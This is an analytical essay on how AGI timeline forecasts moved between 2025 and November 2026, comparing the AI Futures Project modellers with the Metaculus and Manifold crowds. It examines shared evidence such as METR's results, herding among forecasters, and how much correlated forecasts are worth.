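On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their largest change of view. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the milestone after the AC, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

The table shows how the two main forecasters' medians moved. The coding milestone is the SC in the 2025 rows and the AC from 2026. The 2026 rows use TED-AI for AGI. Some dates are approximate because they are calculated from the stated size of a change.

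| When | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, coding | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | – | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | – | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | about end of 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | by end of 2027 | by end of 2027 | see below | see below |

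In November 2025 the group's members put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's median date for AGI was by then four years later than in April. He attributed the first half of that shift to corrections to the timelines model and to a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The second half followed early results from the AI Futures Model.

The main cause of the November 2026 change was METR's report on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report's findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimated that progress had become roughly twice as fast, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further.

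Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the scenario, on the measure where reality had been furthest behind in February. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and the other forecasters' versions had given even lower chances.

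In December 2025 the group moved its dates years later, partly because it had come to expect little help from AI before coding was fully automated. That help then arrived earlier than the group expected. The April 2025 models had a bug and a crude formula, but they may have estimated this early help more accurately than the model that replaced them.

The group used several methods to find a new date:

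| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

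The last method keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. It gives the earliest date, and I trust it least. With Kokotajlo's inputs, it discards more than 96% of the runs, and those that remain had unusual inputs. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the dates later. The group investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

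Even people who took METR's report seriously thought the change went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that small errors in estimating how fast an exponential is accelerating can change the date dramatically.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to the structure of the forecast. METR studied how far AI had automated AI research, but not whether an AI that is superhuman at research would soon match the best experts in every other field, which might take data that only slow work in those fields can supply. People with late dates for AGI usually doubt that step, so the report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that a larger supply of chips for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.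 If so, less of it came from AI doing the research, and the feedback that produces a date in 2027 is weaker than the group assumed.

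## How large is the gap once the forecasts are made comparable?

In April 2025 Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2031, about 15 months later than the Metaculus date of April 2030. The gap grows to two or three years when both forecasts are adjusted to the same level of cognitive ability, with the crowd probably expecting AGI sooner. By November 2026 the modellers expected it much sooner than the crowd did. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028, while the Metaculus forecast from that summer implied about a 22% chance of general AI by then.

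### The dates as published

The table compares forecasts from early 2025, late 2025, and the summer and autumn of 2026. The April 2025 coding forecasts come from Lifland and Jurkovic, and most of the AGI medians come from the AI Futures Project. "Public" forecasts give the date when a system is announced, while "internal" ones give the date when a company has it. A year given without a month means the middle of that year, which is how the AI Futures Project treats its members' less exact predictions.

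| When | Forecast | Milestone | Median | Spread | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metaculus | General AI | Apr 2030 | 50%: Oct 2026–Apr 2038 | Public, any outcome |
| Early 2025 | Manifold | Any intellectual task | First half of 2028 | 14% before 2026, 57% before 2029 | Any outcome |
| Early 2025 | Lifland's two models | SC | 2027 and 2028 | 80%: 2025–2039 and 2025–after 2050 | Internal, no slowdown |
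| Early 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | SC | 2030 | 80%: 2026–after 2050 | Internal, no slowdown |
| Early 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | AGI | 2031 | – | Internal, unclear on slowdowns |
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo, all things considered | AGI | 2028 | – | Internal, unclear on slowdowns |
| Late 2025 | Metaculus | General AI | Jun 2033 | 50%: Oct 2028–Jun 2045 | Public, any outcome |
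| Late 2025 | GATE | All tasks | 2034 | – | Median settings |
| Late 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | AC | Late 2030 | 90th percentile: 2062 | Internal, unclear on slowdowns |
| Late 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | AC | Mid-2032 | 80%: mid-2027–2085 | Internal, unclear on slowdowns |
| Late 2025 | Lifland, all things considered | TED-AI | 2035 | – | Internal, unclear on slowdowns |
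| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo, all things considered | TED-AI | 2030 | – | Internal, unclear on slowdowns |
| Summer 2026 | Metaculus | General AI | Nov 2030 | 50%: Mar 2028–Oct 2036 | Public, any outcome |
| Late 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR | 2027 | – | Internal, no deliberate slowdown |
| Late 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Differs by forecaster | 35–65% before 2028 | Internal, no deliberate slowdown |

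Lifland's mid-2032 date for the automated coder comes from the December 2025 announcement of the AI Futures Model. The group later gave his December 2025 median as early 2032.

The gap also depends on the choice of crowd forecast. In that December announcement, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold questions that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The general AI question alone had a median of about 2033. Kokotajlo's 2030 therefore matched the combined forecast but was about three years earlier than the median for the general AI question.

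GATE's milestone is the closest match to the general AI question, because in principle it includes manual work. Its date of 2034 was about a year later than the crowd's in late 2025. Epoch AI had published GATE in March, when the crowd's date was around 2030. If GATE also gave 2034 then, the gap shrank from about four years to one because the crowd's date moved later.

### Four adjustments

Forecasts of coding automation have to be shifted later to make them comparable with forecasts of general ability. Lifland added one year for this in April 2025. By January 2026, his medians for the two milestones were about three years apart, and Kokotajlo's were about one year apart. But the gap between two medians can overstate the typical wait. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three.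 This implies a median of a little over two years, yet his medians for the automated coder and TED-AI, which comes before superintelligence, were two and a half years apart. These figures can all be right, because medians don't add up when some of the possible delays are very long.

The robotics test makes the crowd's date later, but nobody has measured by how much. The weakly general AI question sets a rough upper limit. A system that passes the general AI question's harder exam, programming and conversation tests should also pass the easier ones, so the crowd shouldn't expect general AI any sooner than weakly general AI. In early 2025 the weakly general AI question had a median of February 2027, 38 months before the general AI date, so the robot can't have added more than about 38 months. It probably added less, since the other tests are harder too. Manifold's yearly markets, which don't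 involve a robot, had a median about two years earlier than Metaculus. Two years is a reasonable guess for the robot's effect at that time, but it wouldn't fit every date, since the upper limit had risen to 68 months by the end of October 2025 and was back at 38 in the summer of 2026.

The difference between internal development and public announcement is much smaller. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that companies' internal models were 1.2 months ahead of their public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. Converting a modeller's date for internal development to a date for public announcement therefore adds about a month, or half a year if the company is unusually secretive.

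Removing the assumption of no slowdown also makes the modellers' dates later, and even a small chance of a slowdown can have a large effect. For example, a forecaster who assumes no slowdown might have a median of April 2030, with a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 70% by the end of 2034. If there is also a 10% chance that governments halt AI development for decades, the overall chance of AGI by any date before the halt ends is 90% of the forecaster's figure. It reaches 50% when the forecaster's figure reaches 55.6%, in early 2031, about ten months after the original median. With a 20% chance of a halt, the median moves by almost three years. These shifts are large because the forecaster's probability rises slowly after the median.

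It isn't clear how much of this correction the 2025 forecasts need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The correction to the AGI date Lifland forecast in April 2025 could be anywhere from zero to the full effect of whatever chance he gave to a halt.

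### Lifland's 2031 and the crowd's 2030

The crowd forecast on Metaculus moved quickly that winter, from January 2032 around December 2024 (with quartiles of July 2027 and April 2043) to April 2030 by February. Lifland's date of 2031 is between the two. The table starts from the February forecast and applies the adjustments in turn. Its largest correction for slowdowns is for a 10% chance of a long halt.

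| Adjustment | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-2031 | April 2030 |
| Date the public announcement | August 2031 | April 2030 |
| Allow for a long halt | August 2031 to June 2032 | April 2030 |
| Remove the robotics test | August 2031 to June 2032 | About spring 2028 |

The adjusted dates are more than three years apart, but they still refer to different levels of ability. TED-AI must equal or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task. According to 80,000 Hours, an AI could easily meet the Metaculus definition without being able to do most remote jobs. Lifland and the crowd would agree only if the crowd expected TED-AI to arrive three or four years after an AI passes the Metaculus tests.

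The crowd's other answers suggest it expected a shorter wait. Its median wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence was about 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in the summer of 2026. Similar answers in early 2025 would have put superintelligence between June and November 2029. TED-AI should come no later than superintelligence, so the crowd's implied date for it was roughly two to three years earlier than Lifland's. Manifold's traders, whose definition of AGI is the closest to TED-AI, had an even earlier median, in the first half of 2028, which was about the same as Kokotajlo's.

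The crowd was therefore probably more optimistic about cognitive ability than Lifland, and the robotics test hid much of the difference. This conclusion assumes that forecasters added time for the robotics test. A credible statement from the developers is enough to pass that test, so a forecaster who expected one might have added none. For that forecaster, 2030 was the date for passing exams, programming problems and a Turing test. Lifland expected AI to outperform the best experts at nearly everything only a year later, which would make him more optimistic than that forecaster. The answers about superintelligence count against this reading, but only a few hundred people gave them.

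### Model outputs and final judgements

In spring 2025, the published Metaculus date for general AI was closer to the main modellers' final judgements than to their models' outputs. Lifland's all-things-considered median for a superhuman coder was mid-2030, three months from the Metaculus date. His time-horizon model gave 2027, almost three years earlier than Metaculus. He later reported the *AI 2027* timelines model's output as December 2028, 16 months earlier than Metaculus. Jurkovic's final date was 21 months earlier than the Metaculus date, and his models' dates were 33 months earlier. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the *AI 2027* team's view as a "3-5 year timeline", and the later end of that range is also about the Metaculus date.

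FutureSearch was an exception. Its model output of 2032 was closer to the crowd's date than its final date of 2033 was, because both were later than the crowd's. The Manifold traders' forecast of early 2028 was also closer to Lifland's model outputs than to his final judgement.

The match with Metaculus weakens when the milestones are more alike. Adding Lifland's one year for the step from coding to AGI moves his model outputs to mid-2028 and December 2029, and his final date to mid-2031. The crowd's April 2030 is then four months from one of the model outputs but 15 months from his final judgement. Also taking two years off the crowd's date to account for the robot requirement moves it to spring 2028, close to the time-horizon model's date and more than three years before Lifland's final date. The original match is therefore not independent support for Lifland's caution about his models,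 because much of the closeness came from comparing a coding milestone with a question that includes a robot.

Lifland's dates at the end of 2025 are better evidence that his judgement moved him towards the crowd. With his inputs, the AI Futures Model put the automated coder in late 2030 and TED-AI around the middle of 2036. He moved the automated coder later, to mid-2032, partly because the model doesn't treat shortages of training data separately, and TED-AI earlier, to January 2035. Both changes brought his dates closer to Metaculus's date of June 2033. The gap shrank from about two and a half years to one year for the automated coder, and from three years to 19 months for TED-AI.

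Kokotajlo adjusted the same model differently. He kept the median it produced from his inputs but gave more probability to very early and very late dates.

### How much probability was early or late?

Metaculus publishes quartiles while the modellers publish 10th and 90th percentiles, so comparing the tails requires an assumption about the shape of each forecast. In late October 2025 the crowd's quartiles were 3.0, 7.6 and 19.6 years away, each about 2.6 times as far as the one before. A bell curve fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time also has a constant ratio between quartiles, so the estimates below use such a curve, with a separate width on each side of the median. The last row needs no curve because the forecasters stated the range themselves.

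| Forecast | Milestone | Before 2028 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | General AI | 37% | 21% |
| Lifland's time-horizon model, April 2025 | SC | 56% | 9% |
| Lifland, all things considered, April 2025 | SC | 28% | at least 19% |
| Jurkovic, all things considered, April 2025 | SC | 41% | 10% |
| FutureSearch, all things considered, April 2025 | SC | 14% | at least 23% |
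| Metaculus, October 2025 | General AI | 19% | 31% |
| Lifland, all things considered, December 2025 | AC | 15% | 31% |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | General AI | 22% | 17% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% | – |

In early 2025, Lifland's forecast and the crowd's had similar medians and similar overall distributions. On the fitted curve, the crowd's 80% interval in February ran from September 2025 to about 2056, while Lifland's ran from 2026 to after 2050. The crowd's range had looked much narrower only because Metaculus reports the middle 50%. The crowd may even have been slightly more uncertain than the curve suggests, because Metaculus displayed a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199, compared with 0.6% on the curve.

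The time-horizon model differs from both. It put more than half of its probability before 2028 and less than a tenth after 2040, although it forecast the same milestone as Lifland's final judgement. He adjusted its forecast mainly by making late dates more likely, which would make sense if he suspected that the model had left something out.

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and the crowd also disagreed most about the chance of a late arrival. In December he gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. The crowd's October curve gives the same 9% for general AI by the end of 2026, but about 20% for no general AI by the end of 2050. Their medians were about three years apart. Someone deciding what to do in 2026 could have used either forecast, but the choice would have mattered a lot more for a 30-year decision, such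 as how to save for a pension.

### Did the gap narrow?

The size of the gap for 2025 depends on the modeller and the starting month. The table gives each modeller's published AGI median relative to the general AI question, before any of the adjustments.

| When | Metaculus | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024–January 2025 | January 2032 | 6 months later | 54 months earlier |
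| February–April 2025 | April 2030 | 15 months later | 21 months earlier |
| October–November 2025 | June 2033 | 24 months later | 35 months earlier |
| January–February 2026 | April 2033 | 21 months later | 28 months earlier |
| April–June 2026 | February 2033 | about 5 months later | about 43 months earlier |

From early spring to late autumn 2025, the crowd's forecast moved further from both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's. The crowd's median moved later by three years and two months, Lifland's by four years and Kokotajlo's by two. If the comparison starts the previous winter, the gap with Lifland still widened, but the gap with Kokotajlo narrowed by a year and a half. The Metaculus median in early spring, early 2030, was unusually early, so any comparison that starts from it exaggerates how far the crowd moved.

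From February 2025 onwards, Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed with each other more than either disagreed with the crowd, whose median was between theirs in every row of the table. In November they were five years apart on the same milestone, despite working in the same group and using the same model. The modellers therefore had no single date for the crowd to agree with.

A gap in months can also be misleading when the forecast dates are getting further away. Relative to the crowd's expected wait, the disagreement hardly changed between the spring and November of 2025, although the forecasts all moved later. Lifland's expected wait was about 1.2 times the crowd's in the spring and about 1.3 times in November, while Kokotajlo's was about 0.6 times the crowd's on both occasions.

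Ratios and differences in years are both imperfect measures of the gap. When a reader of the August 2026 update suggested comparing ratios, Lifland objected that medians of one day and ten days differ tenfold but call for much the same actions. He also thought a one-year difference matters more when AGI is six months away than when it is ten years away, which subtraction doesn't take into account.

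The gap was much wider in November 2026 by either measure. The Metaculus median in the summer was November 2030, while by November every forecaster at the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In spring 2025, Lifland's date for coding automation was three months later than the crowd's date for general AI, but by spring 2026 it was more than two and a half years earlier.

 

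The no-slowdown condition explains some of the gap in November 2026, but it could explain all of it only if the crowd gave a slowdown a high probability. In the summer the crowd gave general AI about a 22% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose it shared the modellers' view of the technology and differed only in allowing for a slowdown. It would then have to give a 37% chance to a slowdown that delays AI past 2027 to bring 35% down to 22%, or a 66% chance to bring 65% down to 22%. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause, so the condition matters more than it did in 2025, but few forecasters are likely to have considered a pause that probable.

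The robotics test accounts for another part of the gap, and the step from research ability to general ability may account for much of the rest. In January 2026 Lifland's medians for coding automation and TED-AI were three years apart. In November the group gave TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving in the same year as the superhuman AI researcher. If Tadepalli is right to doubt the step from research ability to general ability, a Metaculus forecaster could accept all the modellers' claims about automated AI research in 2027 and still reasonably keep 2030 as the date for general AI.

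## Did the crowd and the modellers rely on the same evidence?

The modellers largely relied on the same evidence as one another. Nearly every 2025 forecast of automated coding started from METR's time horizons, and the modellers read, reviewed and sometimes adopted one another's work. The crowd's evidence is harder to trace, because Metaculus and Manifold users need not give a reason when they enter a date or place a bet. The timing of forecast changes suggests that the crowd and the modellers reacted to some of the same news, but it provides little evidence that the crowd copied the modellers.

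### What went into each forecast

A dash in the table means that the published method doesn't use the input.

| Forecast | METR's horizons | RE-Bench | Epoch AI's data | Davidson's research law | Other people's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Manifold | Up to each user | Up to each user | Up to each user | Up to each user | Users can see the crowd's current date |
| Full takeoff model, 2023 | – | – | Epoch AI wrote the code | Yes | Cotra's compute requirement |
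| GATE, March 2025 | – | – | Yes | A related law | Cotra's brain estimates |
| METR's extrapolation, March 2025 | Yes | 7 of 170 tasks | – | – | – |
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | Yes | Through METR's tasks | Prices | From May | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Prices | From May | FutureSearch supplied a third set of estimates |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Yes | Through METR's tasks | – | – | Compared with Kokotajlo's |
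| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Yes | Through METR's tasks | Revenue, for the final judgement | Similar diminishing returns | Crowd date cited, not used |

More of the forecasts rely on METR's results than on any other source, and METR also built RE-Bench. The two models that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 are therefore less independent than they look. Both start from the same doubling time, based on METR's figures, and both use the same odds on whether doublings would speed up. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland allowed 42.5 months for missing skills. About 28 of those months are for long tasks, large codebases, and speed and cost, which he estimated with METR's tasks or Epoch AI's price data. If METR's tasks were a poor guide to real engineering, both models would be wrong in the same direction.

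Davidson's research law became a shared input a month after publication, when Lifland's May revision adopted its diminishing returns. This was the revision's largest change, and on its own it moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later and the other model's 8 months later. The compute-centric models and the *AI 2027* models had little in common before May, but after the revision an error in Davidson's estimate of how quickly research gets harder could affect both.

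The case for separate evidence is strongest for GATE. It uses no time horizons, and its date of 2034 depends on a comparison with the brain and on an imaginary planner's investment decisions. But GATE and Davidson's model both draw on Cotra's work and use a similar research law, so their evidence isn't fully separate either.

### Who read whom?

The most direct link between the crowd and the modellers is FutureSearch, the forecasting company that supplied the third set of estimates for *AI 2027*. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) lists four forecasters, including a top Metaculus forecaster and a "superforecaster". The company's median date for a superhuman coder, 2033, was close to Metaculus's forecast for general AI from later that year.

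FutureSearch's forecast used Lifland's structure, and its team included a Metaculus forecaster, so its agreement with Lifland or the crowd is weaker support than it seems. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains that FutureSearch adopted the method of the other *AI 2027* forecasters and accepted their starting point, the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same 80% interval for that date. FutureSearch made its own judgement of the remaining gaps, above all how long AI would need to learn to work without outside feedback. Schwarz describes the result as fairly in line with crowd forecasts, but warns that a superhuman coder isn't AGI.

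The modellers had also been part of the crowd. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance on Metaculus in 2018 that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Lifland forecast a median of 2041 for weakly general AI there in 2020. Because of how the site weights forecasts, such old ones had almost no effect on its 2025 dates.

The same history discusses social influence unusually openly. In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted early dates from people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts people who expect AGI soon. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035 in about half a year. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks the change came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

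Kokotajlo also changed his forecast in 2025 after hearing other people's arguments. In February he moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's work on benchmarks and gaps had convinced him. He said he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. In August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, he gave a median of about the end of 2029. Changing a forecast because of a good argument is reasonable, but his forecast and the other person's then rely on the same argument and share any mistake in it.

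Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR when he co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, so he had links to both the data and the forecasters.

There is less evidence that the crowd influenced the models. When the AI Futures Project introduced its December 2025 model, it cited the combined Metaculus and Manifold date under the heading "Trust the experts", alongside a survey of researchers and statements from AI companies. It concluded that the experts disagreed too much to be relied on and that it should make its own forecast. None of the model's settings depends on the crowd's date, but knowing that date may still have influenced which parameter values the group found plausible.

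The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts aren't independent of each other either. In Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI, a trader with no view on AI could bet on the Metaculus date.

### What Metaculus shows about its users' reasons

Metaculus users had the chance to read *AI 2027*. ChristianWilliams (2025), in *Forecast AI 2027*, announced a series of questions on the scenario's milestones on 12 June 2025 and thanked the AI Futures team for its input. In November, Metaculus listed "AI 2027" among the topics in its main menu. None of this shows that anyone changed their forecast date because of the scenario.

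The site also has "key factors", developments that users suggest and vote on as likely to move the date. In late October 2025, the five on Anthony's weakly general AI question included neither METR nor *AI 2027*. A war over Taiwan had the most votes, with 27. An AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, presumably a joke about Hitler, came second with 22.

By March 2026, the general AI question had a more serious list of factors. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a dated copy, shows eight of the ten, again with no mention of METR or *AI 2027*. War over Taiwan had the most votes, with 84, and strong regulation of American AI companies had 52. The factor closest to a time horizon, "reliable >50-step agent chains with published evals", had 10. Some labels make little sense, such as one that lists a loss of funding for AI companies as a reason for AGI to come earlier.

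The key factors therefore provide no evidence that METR or *AI 2027* influenced the crowd. They provide only weak evidence that they didn't, because few people vote and the lists mostly cover possible future events. Someone who based their whole forecast on METR's trend line would have no obvious reason to add it to the list.

Comments are no better as a record of the crowd's reasons, because there are so few. The general AI question on Metaculus had 626 comments in mid-October 2025 and 650 in mid-March 2026. Over those five months, the median forecast of about 1,800 forecasters moved 13 months earlier. Even if all 24 new comments had cited METR, they would have come from at most 24 people, little more than 1% of the forecasters.

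Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers indirect evidence that crowds connect AGI dates with benchmarks. In its survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. The two forecasts could have been unrelated, since someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. But the results can't show whether people's view of benchmarks determined their AGI date or the reverse.

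### Who moved, and when?

If forecasters share evidence, their dates should move at about the same time. The table compares how their dates moved around five events. A year without a month means the middle of that year.

| Event | Metaculus, general AI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces o3, December 2024 | January 2032 around December, April 2030 in February | 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December | 2027 in January, 2028 in February |
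| METR's study, March 2025 | No dated reading | 2031 in April | 2028 in April |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | No dated reading | 2033 in July | 2028 in April |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | October 2033 in mid-October | 2035 in November | End of 2029 in August, 2030 in November |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | November 2033 around January, April 2033 in late February | January 2035 in January | December 2030 in January |

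The first row looks like a common reaction to o3, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes the early AGI dates forecast that winter to o3 and its predecessor. But Lifland attributes his own move in December to early versions of the timelines model and to RE-Bench scores that were higher than he would have guessed, so o3 may not explain both his move and the crowd's. Kokotajlo moved in the opposite direction to the crowd.

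METR's study can't have been the source of the date in *AI 2027*, because the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph. The study did affect the two models published with the scenario. Lifland says he moved his AGI median from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025 because of the models' results.

No crowd dates for general AI were published between February and October 2025, so only the question on weakly general AI gives any idea of what happened in between. Its median date moved later by only three months between early 2025 and July, with no sign of a lasting shift to earlier dates after METR's study or *AI 2027*. The median had hardly changed by September, after GPT-5, but by mid-October it was four months later. If GPT-5 disappointed these forecasters, the effect took a while to appear.

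By the end of 2025, both Metaculus and Lifland had moved their AGI dates much later, but Lifland first moved his by two years before GPT-5 was released. He changed his dates mostly because his group had corrected and changed its own models. In an August post published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt responded more directly to METR's measurements of new systems.

Wiblin mostly explains other people's shift to later AGI dates by the limits of reasoning models. Training on mathematics and code hadn't made them good at messier jobs such as organising an event. Analysts also thought that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to repeat that increase in thinking time. Wiblin isn't confident in this explanation, because AI companies have usually found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

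Lifland's and Wiblin's explanations overlap only where Wiblin mentions that the *AI 2027* team had left out the growing difficulty of research and moved its dates later after including it. Wiblin's other reasons could have moved the crowd even if Lifland had never found a mistake in his model, and that mistake did not depend on how broadly reasoning models improved.

### Common news, copying or coincidence?

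Economists who study herding use a standard model, the information cascade, to show how copying can produce a consensus based on very little evidence. In the model, people guess in turn between two answers. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and each hears all the earlier guesses. If the first two people give the same answer, the third should give it too, even if their own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. A thousand people may then agree on the basis of only two clues, and they will be wrong one time in five. If the same thousand people had guessed separately, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

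Copying is a slightly smaller problem on a forecasting site than when people choose between two answers, because a whole probability distribution reveals more of what each person thinks. But Metaculus users can see the community date, and a user with little information of their own may reasonably stay close to it.

The model suggests several ways to tell copying from a reaction to common news:

- Copying should follow a publication and move towards the published date, while common news can move people before anyone has published a forecast.
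- A correction to a model is news about the model and not about AI, so it should matter mostly to people who relied on that model.
- Forecasts made without access to other people's answers should be further apart if copying is important.
- A consensus built on copying contains little private information, so a modest piece of public news can overturn it.

On the first test, the crowd doesn't seem to have followed the *AI 2027* team. Its median date for general AI moved from November 2033 around January 2026 to September 2032 by 15 March, before the team published its own shift to earlier dates in April. A more likely cause is news that both groups had seen. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 persuaded large numbers of programmers in December that AI agents had become useful. But the crowd's median was back at about February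 2033 by June, so some of the March move may have been noise.

The modellers moved their dates much earlier on 10 November 2026, but the Metaculus median afterwards was only seven months earlier than in the summer. It would have moved much further if the crowd had simply taken its date from the modellers. Either the crowd disagreed with them about how soon general AI would follow, or most of it hadn't responded yet.

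The second test needs a daily record. Lifland's revision of 7 May 2025 moved two models' medians by more than a year, with no new AI system to explain the change. If the Metaculus forecast moved to a later date within days of the revision, copying would be the natural explanation. Metaculus has a timeline for each question, so a researcher could check for movement then and in the days after the *AI 2027* team disclosed its coding error in December.

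The third test would require Metaculus to collect some forecasts before showing the community date. The crowd's sudden 27-month move between about June and the summer of 2026 may be an example of the fourth, but the site's heavy weighting of new forecasts could produce such a move without any copying.

The Metaculus and Lifland medians moved in the same direction in all four intervals between comparable readings from the winter of 2024–25 to June 2026, but this could be coincidence. In two of those intervals, the crowd's median shifted by only two months, which is too little to mean much. If both directions were equally likely, two unrelated forecasters would match on both remaining moves a quarter of the time. In practice they would match more often, because every month without AGI pushes both medians later.

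Shared news best explains the moves of winter 2024–25 and spring 2026, when new systems gave everyone a reason to expect AGI sooner. The shift to later dates in autumn 2025 was probably more of a coincidence, since Lifland's reasons mostly concerned his own models. General mood may also have played a part, since forecasters turned pessimistic while the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising quickly. Wiblin points out that the index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than it had before.

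Forecasters can all misread real news in the same way. In Wiblin's January account, one of the main arguments for later dates was that longer thinking had produced most of the gains. By July he was reporting that it had contributed less than people believed. Forecasters who had each reached the earlier view independently would still have shared the mistake.

### How much are correlated forecasts worth?

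A simple formula converts a group of related forecasts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

- n is the number of forecasts.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.
- n_eff is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be equally reliable.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecast has error variance σ², the average of n independent forecasts has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

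Five forecasts are worth 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent ones if their correlation is 0.7, and 5/1.8, or about 2.8, if it is 0.2. Adding more people doesn't help much, because the effective number of independent forecasts, n_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. All 1,900 forecasters on the general AI question would be worth about 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.7, and five at 0.2. Adding one forecaster with a different kind of evidence could help more than adding another thousand who follow the same news.

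The formula is exact when all the forecasts are equally reliable, every pair has the same correlation, and they are combined in a plain average. AGI forecasts meet these conditions only roughly, because their distributions are skewed towards late dates and Metaculus uses a weighted median. More fundamentally, ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which nobody can measure until AGI arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic use a correlation of 0.7 in their simulation, but it is between the sizes of different skill gaps within one forecast, not between two forecasters' errors.

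In August 2026, the AI Futures Project first used time horizons, coding uplift and revenue to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and took this as "some reason to be somewhat more confident". He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give. Adjusting *AI 2027* for the actual pace of progress gave a similar date, which he called another interesting convergence.

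The three methods use different measurements, so some of their errors should be close to independent. METR's test tasks could be unrepresentative without affecting a company's revenue, and employees could exaggerate how much AI helps them without affecting METR's results.

Each of the three methods estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then turns that amount into a date, with the same assumptions about chips, staff and AI's help with research. If chip supply grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates are too early. Kokotajlo also chose the threshold for each method, so a mistake about what an automated coder must be able to do could affect all of them. The comparison with *AI 2027* isn't an outside check either, because the scenario's dates began as his own forecast.

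The forecasters acknowledged part of this problem, writing that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose parameters, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo's three answers are therefore better evidence than Lifland's, but avoiding the results is only a partial safeguard, because someone who has thought about AGI dates for years can often tell which guesses will lead to a familiar answer.

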